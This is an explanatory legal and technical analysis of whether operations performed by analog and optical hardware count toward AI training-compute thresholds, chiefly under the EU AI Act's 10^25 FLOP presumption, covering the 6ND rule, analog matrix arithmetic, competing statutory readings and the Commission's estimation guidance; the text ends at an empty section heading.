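# Counting analog and optical operations toward AI training-compute thresholds

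## What an operation is, and what analog and optical hardware does instead

Training compute is the total number of mathematical operations used to train an AI model. Several laws use it to decide which models need extra oversight. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, while a 2023 US executive order and later state laws in California and New York set theirs at 10^26. The thresholds refer to floating-point operations, or to integer and floating-point operations, the two kinds of arithmetic that digital chips perform. Analog and optical hardware can do some of the same work with electric currents or beams of light, without adding or multiplying digital numbers. Lawyers and engineers have written very little on whether such work counts toward a threshold.

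### Why laws count operations

Regulators want to identify the most capable models early, but before a model exists, its compute is easier to measure than its capability. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and its loss, or error in predicting data. Lower loss tends to go with better performance on real tasks. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) sets out the case for using compute in law. A developer can estimate it before training from the planned model size and amount of data, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model. Cutting compute to stay under a threshold normally produces a weaker model, which discourages evasion. Training also costs more as compute increases. At the rental price Heim and Koessler assume, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million and one of 10^26 about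 $70 million, which keeps most small firms out of scope.

Compute is still only a rough guide to danger, because its correlation with loss is loose, as are those between loss and capability and between capability and risk. Heim and Koessler therefore want thresholds used only as a first filter, followed by proper evaluations. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker expects current thresholds to fail, partly because small models with better training data now beat much larger ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that reinforcement learning and the compute used to run a model have become relatively more important, though pre-training compute still matters. *Beyond Training* (2026) also considers the thresholds a useful pre-screen at the training stage. Any threshold depends on measuring compute reliably, which *Hardware-Level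 Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists among the unverified assumptions behind the thresholds, noting that regulators rely on figures developers report themselves. Before measuring compute on non-digital hardware, the developer also has to decide what to count.

### Operations and number formats

The INT8 format stores an integer, or whole number, in eight bits, which is enough for 256 different values. A floating-point number works like scientific notation. Some bits hold the significant digits and others hold an exponent, so the same format can cover very large and very small quantities. FP32, FP16 and FP8 are floating-point formats of 32, 16 and 8 bits. BF16 also has 16 bits but uses more of them for the exponent than FP16 does.

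One FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP measures a total and FLOP/s measures a speed, but people often confuse the two. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which has a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s in FP16 and would complete about 1.9×10^20 FLOP in a week at that speed. Reaching 10^25 FLOP in a week would take about 53,000 of these chips running at peak speed.

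Most of a neural network's arithmetic consists of multiply-accumulates, which multiply an input by a weight and add the result to a running sum. Many chips do this in one instruction, but by convention it counts as two operations. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of notable models, follows this convention on its methods page, *Estimation*, because chipmakers report speeds the same way. A developer who counted each multiply-accumulate as one operation would report half the total for the same model.

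Epoch AI makes no adjustment for number format. It counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 32-bit one, and for older models that used integer arithmetic, its database reports integer operations. Hooker objects to such equal treatment in the US executive order, since lower precision usually reduces a model's performance. Hooker also objects that the EU's AI Act does not specify how to handle integer operations, so a developer who trains with integers might avoid the count altogether. This is the closest existing parallel to the analog question, since in both cases training work that would otherwise count might be left out of the total because of how the hardware represents numbers.

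### Where the 6ND rule comes from

For language models there is a standard shortcut. If a model has N parameters (the adjustable weights) and trains on D tokens (words or pieces of words), its training compute is

C ≈ 6ND.

*All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, derives the rule from one layer of the network. A layer with p inputs and m outputs has a p × m weight matrix W, and a batch of b tokens enters it as a b × p matrix X.

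In the forward pass, the layer computes Y = XW. Y has b × m entries, and each takes p multiply-accumulates. Each multiply-accumulate counts as two operations, so the forward pass takes 2bpm operations.

Training then requires calculating how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. The calculation works backward from the network's output, and at this layer it yields a matrix of errors E, the same shape as Y. Two more products follow. One is EWᵀ, which carries the errors back to the previous layer (the superscript means that rows and columns swap places). Each of its b × p numbers is a sum of m terms, so it again takes 2bpm operations. The other is XᵀE, which gives the gradient, the direction and size of the desired change, for every weight. Each of its p × m numbers is a sum over b tokens, so it also takes 2bpm operations.

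The layer has p × m weights, so summing p × m over all layers gives N, and summing b over all batches gives D.

| Step | Matrix product | Operations over the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | XW | 2ND |
| Passing errors back | EWᵀ | 2ND |
| Weight gradients | XᵀE | 2ND |

The forward pass and the step that passes errors back both multiply by the stored weights, which stay fixed while a batch goes through. Computing the weight gradients means multiplying two sets of numbers that both change with every batch. A device that stores W physically can therefore compute XW and, with suitable wiring, EWᵀ, but it needs another mechanism for XᵀE.

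The rule omits normalisation and the final updating of the weights, which are small enough to ignore. Attention, the part of a language model that compares tokens with one another, is a larger omission. How To Scale Your Model gives the ratio of attention operations to operations in the products with weights as the sequence length divided by eight times the model's width. At a width of about 8,000, attention takes more operations than those products only when sequences exceed about 64,000 tokens. In a mixture-of-experts model, where each token passes through only some of the weights, N is the number of weights active for a token.

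DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model of this type, shows how the rule compares with a count based on chips. Austin, in the Korean edition of *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, multiplies 6 by the model's 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens to get an architecture-based estimate of about 3.3×10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek also reported 2.79 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, which could have delivered 1.52×10^25 FLOP at peak speed. Dividing the estimate by this peak figure gives a utilisation of 21.7%. A hardware-based estimate multiplies the number of chips by peak speed, running time and utilisation, so its accuracy depends on the utilisation figure. Assuming full utilisation here would put the model above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, although the actual work was a third of that threshold. For this reason, Epoch AI prefers to count from the architecture where it can.

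An architecture-based estimate is also the same whichever machine did the work. But a hardware-based estimate requires a peak speed in operations per second, a figure that needs some explanation for an analog device.

### A matrix product without arithmetic steps

Take a small invented example, a layer with two inputs and two outputs. The inputs are 1 and 2. The first output has weights 1 and 2, the second has weights 3 and 4:

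y₁ = 1×1 + 2×2 = 5
y₂ = 3×1 + 4×2 = 11

A digital chip needs four multiplications and two additions. The usual convention gives eight operations because it counts a full multiply-accumulate, or two operations, for each of the four weights, even when the product is added to an empty sum.

An analog memory array gets the same answer from a grid of wires. Two input wires cross two output wires, and an adjustable resistive device joins them at each crossing. The conductance of the device, which is how readily it lets current through, stores the weight. Let the four conductances be 10, 20, 30 and 40 microsiemens, and put 0.1 volts on the first input wire and 0.2 volts on the second. By Ohm's law the current through each device equals its conductance times the voltage across it, so 1 and 4 microamps flow into the first output wire, and 3 and 8 into the second. By Kirchhoff's current law, currents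 that meet in a wire add up. The output wires carry 5 and 11 microamps. (For negative weights, designers typically use two devices and subtract one current from the other.)

The currents in the array all flow at once, and no part of it held the number 3, multiplied it by 1 and stored the result. In principle, a grid with a million devices gives its answer about as fast as a grid with four.

Light can do the same calculation. For example, an optical device can take in a 2-milliwatt beam and a 4-milliwatt beam, on different wavelengths so that they do not interfere. It splits each beam in half, sending 1 milliwatt of the weaker beam and 2 of the stronger toward each of two outputs. Filters on the way to the first output let through 10% of the weaker beam and 20% of the stronger. Filters on the way to the second let through 30% and 40%. A light detector at each output responds to the total power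 that lands on it, which is 0.5 milliwatts at the first and 1.1 at the second, or 5 and 11 in tenths of a milliwatt. Other optical designs make the beams interfere on purpose and store weights in their relative phase, but the physics of the device sums the contributions in a similar way.

The inputs began as digital numbers, though, and the next stage usually needs digital numbers again, so converters translate in both directions. One kind turned the digital 1 into 0.1 volts, and another measured 5 microamps and output a digital 5. The accuracy of the result is limited by the converters' resolution and by noise in the array, which might deliver 5.1 microamps instead of 5. Converters sit wherever a signal crosses between digital and analog or optical hardware. In a hybrid training run, which uses both, this can happen at every layer for every token.

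The number of conversions grows more slowly than the number of digital operations the array replaces. An array with n inputs and n outputs needs n conversions on the way in and n on the way out, and it replaces 2n² digital operations. The 2×2 example needs four conversions and replaces eight operations. An array with a thousand inputs and a thousand outputs needs 2,000 conversions and replaces two million operations.

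### What one could count

A regulator faced with this array could try to count physical events, but it is hard to choose which ones. Reading a current of 5 microamps for 100 nanoseconds moves about three million electrons along the wire. Reading it for twice as long moves six million but gives the same answer. These totals depend on how the engineers set up the measurement and are unrelated to how much the model learns.

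The digital work at the edges, which ordinary chips do before the signal enters the array and after it comes out, is much easier to count. It includes preparing inputs, combining results from several arrays, and applying functions that analog parts handle badly. In the 2×2 example, it comes to zero arithmetic operations and four conversions. Whether a conversion counts as an operation is debatable, since it produces a digital number but doesn't add or multiply anything. The answer hardly matters for large arrays. Even if each conversion counts as one operation, the conversions for the array with a thousand inputs and a thousand outputs would add only a thousandth as many operations as the digital computation it replaces.

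The digital-equivalent count is the number of digital operations that would do the same job, which is eight for the small array. Manufacturers already advertise chips using such counts. Peddie (2026), in *EnCharge brings analog compute to M.2*, reports a target of 200 TOPS (trillions of operations per second) at 8.25 watts for EnCharge's EN100, an analog chip on a small plug-in card. An analog array doesn't execute a countable list of instructions, so its share of such a rating has to be a digital equivalent. A hardware-based estimate can use this rating in the same way as a digital chip's.

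The digital equivalent of an operation becomes ambiguous once the device does something other than a plain matrix product. The German firm Q.ANT has announced a photonic processor that performs a discrete Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into frequencies, in one pass of light (Photonics Online, *Q.ANT Unveils NPU Gen 2+*). A digital chip could compute that transform directly from its definition, in roughly 8n² operations for n points, or with the standard fast algorithm, in roughly 5n log₂ n. For 1,024 points, the direct method takes about 8.4 million operations, some 160 times the fast algorithm's 51,000. Both counts are valid equivalents, so a rule based on equivalents would have to name the digital method it compares against.

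### The literal reading and the measure reading

These counts reflect two ways of reading a threshold. On the literal reading, only operations on digital integers or floating-point numbers count, so the total includes the digital work at the edges of the analog part and whatever else ran on ordinary chips, but not the analog part itself. On the measure reading, all training computation counts, and FLOP is only the unit in which the law expresses it, much as horsepower is a unit for the output of engines. The analog part is then counted at its digital equivalent. The names of these readings are shorthand and appear in none of the statutes.

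The ordinary meaning of the words supports the literal reading. A company that faces legal duties can fairly expect "floating-point operation" to mean an operation on floating-point numbers, and Hooker's worry about integers in the EU text arises only because a reader might take the phrase literally. The literal reading also avoids the argument over which digital method is the right comparison.

The best argument for the measure reading is the purpose of the laws. They count compute because it tracks capability, and two models with the same weights have the same capabilities even if electrical currents did half the multiplying for one of them. Heim and Koessler define training compute broadly enough to fit this reading. They are agnostic between "integer operations, floating-point operations (FLOP), or other operations" because today's reliance on floating point could change. Both scholars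 favour thresholds, and their definition does not bind a court. Hooker, a critic of thresholds, says FLOP appeals to policymakers because the count stays the same whatever hardware does the training. That is true of an estimate based on the model's architecture, but not of a literal tally of what the machine did.

Noise may make an analog operation worth less than a digital one, but an 8-bit operation is also worth less than a 32-bit one, and the usual counting conventions already ignore that difference. Noise is a reason to debate how many digital operations an analog one should count as, but zero is a poor choice for operations that train a model.

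### How much would have to go uncounted

Under the literal reading a developer could in principle bring a large model below a threshold by moving work off digital chips. The arithmetic is short. Let C be the size of the run in digital-equivalent operations, T the threshold, and f the share of the run that goes uncounted. The counted part is (1 − f)C, and it stays at or below T when

f ≥ 1 − T/C.

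One outside estimate for a 2026 frontier run is about 1.3×10^27 FLOP, assuming about 200,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for three months at 40% utilisation. The other two sizes in the table are illustrative.

| Size of run (C) | Share uncounted to stay within 10^25 | Share uncounted to stay within 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 2×10^25 | 50% | none needed |
| 2×10^26 | 95% | 50% |
| 1.3×10^27 | 99.2% | about 92% |

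Under the 6ND split, if analog hardware did only the entire forward pass, f would be about one third, and the largest run that could stay within a threshold would be 1.5 times the threshold. If it also passed errors back, f would rise to two thirds and the limit to three times the threshold. That would still leave about 4.3×10^26 counted operations for the frontier run, well over either threshold, so getting under one would also require moving weight-gradient computation to analog hardware.

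Even then, attention is an obstacle. With sequences of 8,000 tokens and a width of 8,000, the textbook formula gives attention one eighth as many operations as the weight products, or one ninth of the total. Hardware that can multiply only by stored weights would leave that ninth on digital chips, so f could not rise above 89%. A frontier developer therefore could not get under 10^26 this way without hardware that also handles attention, and getting under 10^25 would leave less than 1% of the run for all the remaining digital work. But the developer of a model just above a threshold would need to move only a modest share of the training, and the choice between the two readings could decide whether the law's extra duties apply.

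### Use in training as of December 2026

As of 5 December 2026, no developer appears to have reported training a large public model on analog or optical hardware. This is an inference from the lack of known reports, since no published survey confirms it, and Epoch AI notes that papers often omit the details needed to estimate compute. The past year's announcements also suggest this. Researchers have trained smaller networks with scattered light and in analog memory arrays, while commercial products are mostly for running existing models.

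In November 2026, Q.ANT paired its photonic processor with an AMD graphics chip to run a large language model, with optical Fourier transforms in place of an attention layer. The statement in Photonics Online describes running the model but does not mention training it, and Q.ANT does not plan to sell systems that combine its two latest processors until the second half of 2027. Peddie's *TetraMem 12nm analog chip* (2026) describes an electrical design that holds up to 64 million 4-bit parameters for audio, vision and small language models. DeepSeek-V3 uses nearly 600 times as many parameters for a single token. Lightmatter, a US photonics company, has built a photonic processor for AI, but its *A New Kind of Computer* (2025) describes the processor as research and linking chips together as the company's current commitment.

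Some systems that sound physical were trained digitally. Unconventional AI's *Introducing Un-0* (2026) describes an image generator built on coupled oscillators, units whose rhythms influence one another. The oscillators are simulated with ordinary digital operations, which count under either reading. Similarly, a Chinese team built a digital twin, or software copy, of an optical computer. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Chinese researchers may have solved optical computing's biggest headache* that researchers can train on the copy before they use the optical equipment.

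The commercial claim closest to training comes from the Chinese chip developer Anatrix, whose AX100 represents a matrix equation as a circuit and reads off the answer once the circuit settles. According to Global Times' *Chinese firm unveils world's first fully integrated analog chip* (2026), a method tested with the chip cut the computation needed to update parameters by 92% in one unnamed AI model and 56% in another. The 92% is a saving on the update step alone, which takes so little compute in ordinary training that 6ND leaves it out. It is unrelated to the uncounted share of a frontier run, which also happens to be 92%.

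## The EU AI Act: a 10^25 presumption and a definition of "floating-point operation"

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training takes more than 10^25 floating-point operations, but the provider (the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market) can try to show otherwise. The provider of a model below the threshold can still come under the same duties by other routes. For a hybrid training run, the choice between the literal and the measure reading therefore mostly determines who has to prove what, and how early.

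### The presumption in Article 51

The threshold matters only for general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Article 51(1), as it appears in the European Commission's *Article 51*, places such a model in a stricter class, "with systemic risk", if it meets either of two conditions. Under point (a), the model has high-impact capabilities, evaluated with suitable technical tools such as benchmarks. Under point (b), the Commission decides that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those in point (a). Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to meet point (a) if the cumulative "amount of computation used for its training measured in floating point operations" exceeds 10^25.

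The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models, according to the copy of *Article 3* published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. The presumption is based on this relative standard, which rises as the most advanced models improve, while the 10^25 threshold stays fixed until someone changes it.

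Providers in the stricter class have to evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Its powers, which it lists in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, include demanding access to a model, imposing fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover and having a model withdrawn from the market.

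### The definition, word by word

Article 3(67) defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". Under the definition, these numbers are a subset of the real numbers that computers typically store as an integer of fixed precision and an exponent that scales it. A computer can store 6.25, for example, as 25 × 2^−2.

Read literally, this definition omits integer arithmetic, because an INT8 value has no exponent and the definition mentions integers only as components of a floating-point number. On that reading, it is narrower than the 2023 US executive order, which also names integer operations. A voltage on a wire or the power of a light beam fits the definition even less well, since it has neither an exponent nor a fixed number of digits.

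The word "typically" in the definition is a weak basis for counting analog operations. It could be read to mean that floating-point numbers are a set of values that are usually, but not necessarily, stored on a computer, so a conductance that stands for 6.25 would also represent a floating-point number. But the integer 3 is in that set too, as 3 × 2^0, so this reading would make nearly all integer arithmetic floating-point arithmetic. The term would no longer distinguish the two, and engineers do not use it that way.

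The word "involving" offers a stronger case for counting analog operations. Inputs to an analog memory array often start as floating-point numbers, and its outputs are often converted back to them, so the multiplication in between arguably involves floating-point numbers. But the definition doesn't specify how large an operation is. An array with a thousand inputs and a thousand outputs performs one matrix product, which is itself a mathematical operation, so a count of one would fit the definition as well as a count of two million. Digital chips avoid this ambiguity by the convention of counting two operations per multiply-accumulate, and analog hardware would have to rely on a digital-equivalent count.

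The words "or assignment" in the definition make storing a value count as an operation, though the usual conventions ignore it. If a chip stores the running sum after each multiply-accumulate, a strict count would be three operations (multiply, add, assign) where engineers count two, and every total would rise by half. At the edge of an analog array, a converter's output would count as an assignment if the system stores it as a floating-point number, but such conversions are too few to matter for large arrays. Even for ordinary chips, experts who advise on the threshold do not apply the definition literally. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues, 2025) proposes counting only matrix multiplications in practice.

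### The case for the literal reading

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which interprets a different AI rule, lists the standard legal methods for interpreting a disputed EU text. Literal interpretation uses the ordinary meaning of the words, systematic interpretation uses the surrounding text and related law, and teleological interpretation uses the provision's purpose. Lawyers also consider proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that a provision should be read so that it has a practical effect.

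The literal reading rests mainly on the Act's definition. Legislators defined "floating-point operation" in the Act instead of leaving its meaning to engineers, and the definition concerns floating-point numbers. In paragraph 5 of its July 2025 guidelines (copy at PPC Land, 2025), the Commission refers to that definition, Article 3(67), for the meaning of FLOP in the threshold. Without this reference, a lawyer might argue that Article 51(2), which omits the hyphen, uses a different, undefined term.

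Annex XIII, which lists the criteria for designating models individually, supports the literal reading. Its point (c) concerns the amount of training computation, "measured in floating point operations or indicated by a combination of other variables", including cost, time or energy. Article 51(2) contains only the first half of that phrase. One can infer that the legislators deliberately allowed other indicators only where the Commission makes a reasoned decision about a particular model, and that they meant the automatic presumption to depend on a plain count of operations.

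A provider also needs to be able to work out its obligations from the Act's text, because it has two weeks to notify the Commission and risks a large fine. The Act has no rule for converting operations performed with currents or light into floating-point operations. A provider that excluded its analog work could therefore argue, with some justification, that it had applied the only definition available.

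### The case for the measure reading

The measure reading starts from the grammar of Article 51(2). The amount of computation used for training has to exceed 10^25, and "measured in floating point operations" gives the unit, as horsepower does for engines. On this view, Article 3(67) is still needed to define the unit. The literal reading requires treating "computation used for its training" as if it meant "floating-point operations used for its training".

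Annex XIII also supports this reading, because it allows cost, time and energy to indicate an amount of computation. That amount must therefore be something other than a count of floating-point operations, which is only one way of expressing it. Article 51(2) uses the same phrase, "amount of computation", and lawyers normally give a repeated phrase one meaning within a law. The argument from the annex for the literal reading is therefore much weaker, since the annex may well limit the presumption to one unit but does not limit what that unit measures.

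Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes training compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". The cumulative amount includes computation for any activity meant to make the model more capable before its release, and the recital's examples are pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. The test is therefore the computation's purpose, and the recital has no exception for the kind of machine. An analog array that computes the forward pass in pre-training is plainly being used to enhance the model's capabilities. EU courts use recitals to interpret articles but not to override them, so Recital 111 supports the measure reading only if the text of Article 51(2) allows it, as its grammar suggests it does.

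Recital 112 partly addresses the worry about fair warning. According to the recital, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, providers can anticipate crossing the threshold because training takes planning, including "the upfront allocation of compute resources". A company that reserves months on analog machines has made such an allocation. It also knows its model's size and the amount of training data, so it can calculate 6ND before training starts.

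*Effet utile* gives the measure reading only limited support. If analog training went uncounted, the presumption would lose its effect for those models, but the Act's purpose would not fail altogether because it has other ways to reach them. The lack of a conversion rule remains the most serious objection. It does not defeat the measure reading for multiplication by stored weights, because the existing convention of two operations per weight gives the same count on any device. For a device whose digital equivalent is ambiguous, such as one that performs a Fourier transform with light, the provider would have to guess which digital method the Commission had in mind. The measure reading therefore has the better case for analog memory arrays, but a weaker one for more exotic hardware. This is a judgement about the text, and no court appears to have ruled on it.

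### A test case: training with integers only

Integer-only training raises the same problem for the definition, even on a digital computer. By the 6ND estimate, a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens using only integers, would take 1.2×10^25 operations to train. Under the literal reading, the count is zero because training involves no floating-point numbers, but under the measure reading the model exceeds the threshold.

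The literal result is hard to defend except on the wording. An integer multiplication is a discrete, countable step on a digital chip, and it trains the model just as a floating-point multiplication would. The literal result also leaves open the loophole that Hooker warned about, and changing a number format is easier than building a new kind of computer. Developers would find it difficult to escape completely, because they usually keep some floating-point arithmetic for scaling and for updating weights, but those steps could be a small part of the total computation.

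Erben and colleagues come closest to addressing this case, in a study they wrote for the Commission's Joint Research Centre that gives their own views. In an annex on measurement, they recommend that "all operations should be counted equally regardless of precision", with FP32, FP16 and FP8 as examples. Elsewhere, for models such as BitNet, which replaces matrix multiplications with binary operations and additions, they recommend counting the "actual operations performed" instead of full-precision equivalents. They suggest that the 6 in 6ND could fall to as little as 0.16 for such models.

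They derive that number from energy use. By the figures they use, a multiplication and an addition in FP16 take 7.66 picojoules, against 0.20 for the corresponding BitNet steps, about 38 times less. Dividing the 6 in 6ND by 38.3 gives 0.16. But using less energy per operation doesn't reduce the number of operations, so the result is not a count of operations performed. If every multiplication were removed and every addition kept, 3ND operations would remain. The study's footnote also presents 0.16ND as an estimate for running BitNet, although 6ND is a formula for training.

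The choice of rule makes an enormous difference. Suppose the invented model uses BitNet's one-bit weights and has integer arithmetic in every training step:

| Counting rule | Operations | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Literal reading of Article 3(67) | 0 | No |
| Scaled by energy (0.16ND) | 3.2×10^23 | No |
| Additions only (3ND) | 6×10^24 | No |
| Measure reading (6ND) | 1.2×10^25 | Yes |

If analog hardware did all the training instead, the first and last rows would be the same. The energy rule would be a poor one to carry over, because low energy use is a main reason for building analog hardware, and the more energy-efficient a device was, the less of its work would count.

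A regulator might prefer to count integer operations and exclude analog ones because only the integer operations are digital. That rule is workable and close to the US wording, but it has the least support in the EU text. Article 3(67) leaves out both kinds of operation, so counting integer operations already requires an argument from the Act's purpose or from the grammar of Article 51(2), and neither argument depends on the hardware being digital.

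### If the presumption does not apply

Suppose the literal reading prevails, and a developer carries out a hybrid training run of 2×10^25 digital-equivalent operations. Analog hardware does the forward pass and propagates the errors backward, which is two thirds of the work by the 6ND split. Only the remaining third counts, about 6.7×10^24 operations, so the presumption does not apply.

The model can still belong in the stricter class under Article 51(1)(a), because the condition there is high-impact capabilities and the compute threshold only creates a presumption of them. Under *Article 52*, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting that condition, or of learning that it will. A provider whose model matches the best models on benchmarks would therefore have to notify the Commission, however many operations its training used.

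Without the presumption, though, classifying a model would take longer. Nobody can test a capability before it exists, and recital 111 acknowledges that a model's full range of capabilities may become better understood only after its release. The provider would also have much more room to argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities, because the Act has no score that separates those capabilities from others.

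The Commission can also designate a model under Article 52(4), on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel, a body of independent experts. It then has to consider the Annex XIII criteria, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the data set, for example in tokens
- the amount of training computation, in floating-point operations or as indicated by cost, time or energy
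- the kinds of input and output
- benchmarks and evaluations, including autonomy and access to tools
- impact on the internal market through reach, presumed at 10,000 registered business users in the EU
- the number of registered end-users.

Energy would be the least useful indicator for an analog run, because efficient hardware could easily make a large computation look small. Data on energy should exist, since providers already have to document known or estimated consumption under Annex XI, as *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* (Digital Watch) notes. Cost and time are better indicators, although the price of new hardware may reflect its novelty more than the work it does. The first two criteria, parameters and tokens, are the most useful. They are the N and D of 6ND, so the Commission could use them to make an architecture-based estimate for a hybrid run without deciding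 what a floating-point operation is.

These routes work best for a model near the frontier, whose benchmark results and users would attract attention. They work less well for a model just over 10^25, which a modest amount of analog work could bring under the threshold. Frontier runs are estimated at about 130 times the threshold, so a model at 1.2×10^25 probably does not match the most advanced ones and, without the presumption, may escape the stricter class. That is a loss to someone who values early notice of a wide group of models, but not to someone who thinks 10^25 is now too low.

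### Rebuttal and amendment

The measure reading can also err in the other direction, by covering a model that noisy analog training made weaker than expected from its operation count. Under Article 52(2), the provider may present, with its notification, "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, does not present systemic risks. Poor benchmark results would be relevant evidence. If the arguments are not good enough, the Commission must reject them and the model stays in the stricter class.

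An argument that the operations were not floating-point ones does not fit Article 52(2), because it concerns whether the model crossed the threshold and has no bearing on the model's risks. A provider that reads the definition literally would more likely not notify the Commission, and defend that choice if challenged. Alternatively, it could notify as a precaution while disputing the count.

Wrongly including a model is easier to correct than wrongly excluding one. If the measure reading wrongly includes a model, the provider already knows about the model and can object at once. If the literal reading wrongly excludes one, the Commission has to discover that the model exists and then build a case for designating it. After designation, the provider must wait at least six months to request reassessment and must give new reasons. At least as a matter of policy, this difference favours counting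 analog work provisionally and letting providers contest the result.

The Commission can also change the thresholds and add to the benchmarks and indicators through delegated acts, which amend or supplement parts of a law without a full legislative procedure. Article 51(3) requires it to do so when necessary, in light of developments "such as algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". A separate power in Article 52(4) covers the Annex XIII criteria. Either the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can block a delegated act by objecting within three months, or six if they extend the period.

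Lowering the threshold would be a poor way to cover analog training. To catch the hybrid run above on the literal reading, the threshold would have to fall below 6.7×10^24, which would also bring in many smaller digital models, and a fully analog run would still count as zero. A new indicator based on digital-equivalent operations would target analog training better, and it arguably fits the Article 51(3) power to supplement indicators. That power covers thresholds, benchmarks and indicators but not definitions, so rewriting Article 3(67) would take an amending law from Parliament and the Council.

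### What is in force in December 2026

Parliament and the Council amended the Act in 2026 but did not change the definition of "floating-point operation" or the 10^25 presumption. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists all 43 numbered amendments, and none of them touches Article 3(67), Article 51, Article 52 or Annex XIII. In Article 3, the legislators replaced only the definition of "safety component" and added two categories of company size. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes "targeted amendments" to deal with implementation problems, chiefly late standards and a heavy compliance burden for high-risk AI systems.

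The only relevant change is to Article 97, on delegated powers, which the legislators reworded to add new powers to its list. The powers in Articles 51(3) and 52(4) remain on the list and keep their original term of five years from 1 August 2024, which renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes renewal.

*EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reported that an internal Commission note from February 2026 made a review of the compute threshold one of the year's priorities and moved the systemic-risk criteria down the list. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update, that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 within months, and that the Commission had not committed to a change. The Commission appears to have adopted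 no delegated act on the threshold by 5 December 2026, so the 2024 wording of the definition, the presumption and the designation criteria still applies.

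## The Commission's guidance on estimating training compute

The AI Act sets its threshold in floating-point operations but gives providers no method for counting them. The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) provides one. The annex does not mention analog or optical hardware, but most of its rules apply to a hybrid training run without much difficulty. The exception is the hardware's peak speed, which a provider has to enter in FLOP per second even if the machine has no such rating.

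The guidelines do not bind providers or the courts. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, and it could reject the Commission's way of counting. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, so a provider that counts differently risks a fine.

### What goes into the total

The Commission's general rule is that providers should "account for all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". It chose a general rule because training methods change too quickly for a complete list. The Commission adds that any compute directly contributing to parameter updates counts. An optical device that does the forward pass in pre-training contributes in this way, since the updates depend on its output. The rule leaves open only whether the device's work is "compute".

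The question of how to count analog and optical operations may come up sooner for synthetic data than for training itself. A provider that trains on generated data that is not publicly accessible has to count the forward passes that produced it, including those for data it discarded. If it generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, it counts the forward passes for all 100. In their study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues recommend excluding the compute used to generate data that could be reused to train other models.

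Generating data means running a finished model, which most commercial analog and optical products are designed to do. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters writes 10 trillion tokens on analog chips, and the provider trains a new model on the best tenth. At two operations per parameter per token, the forward passes take 2×10^24 digital-equivalent operations, a fifth of the EU threshold. These operations count under the measure reading but not under the literal reading.

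The European Commission also lists compute that providers may leave out, such as evaluations and other purely diagnostic work, exploratory research, and the training of separate models used as teachers or judges. Test signals sent through an analog array to calibrate it would probably count as diagnostic, although the list does not mention them.

Providers may also leave out the recomputation of activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass that the backward pass needs again. A chip that is short of memory can discard activations and recompute them later, using ordinary floating-point operations that a strict tally would include. The exclusion suggests that the Commission wants to know how much work the training method requires, which can differ from what the machine executes. This only modestly supports the measure reading, because ignoring redundant digital operations is a smaller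 step than counting optical ones.

### A free choice of method, with a record

Providers may use any estimation method, provided that in their best judgement the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. The Commission allows this margin because precise estimates are hard to make, especially before training ends. It expects providers to document their assumptions, method and uncertainties.

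The first estimate is due before the main pre-training run starts. If the estimate reaches the threshold, the provider should notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the figure in FLOP to two significant digits and describing any approximations. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider should keep monitoring compute use during training and for the rest of the model's lifecycle.

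A provider that leaves out optical work is making an assumption about what counts as an operation, and should record that assumption. It may never have to send the record to the Commission, because its estimate could stay below the threshold. But providers of general-purpose models must also keep technical documentation covering the computing resources used in training, except for certain open-source models without systemic risk. Erben and colleagues note that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can request this documentation. The office sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August 2026, according to the lawyer Andreas Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026). A provider in doubt could also ask the AI Office first, since the guidelines encourage informal contact during training.

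### Equal weight for every operation

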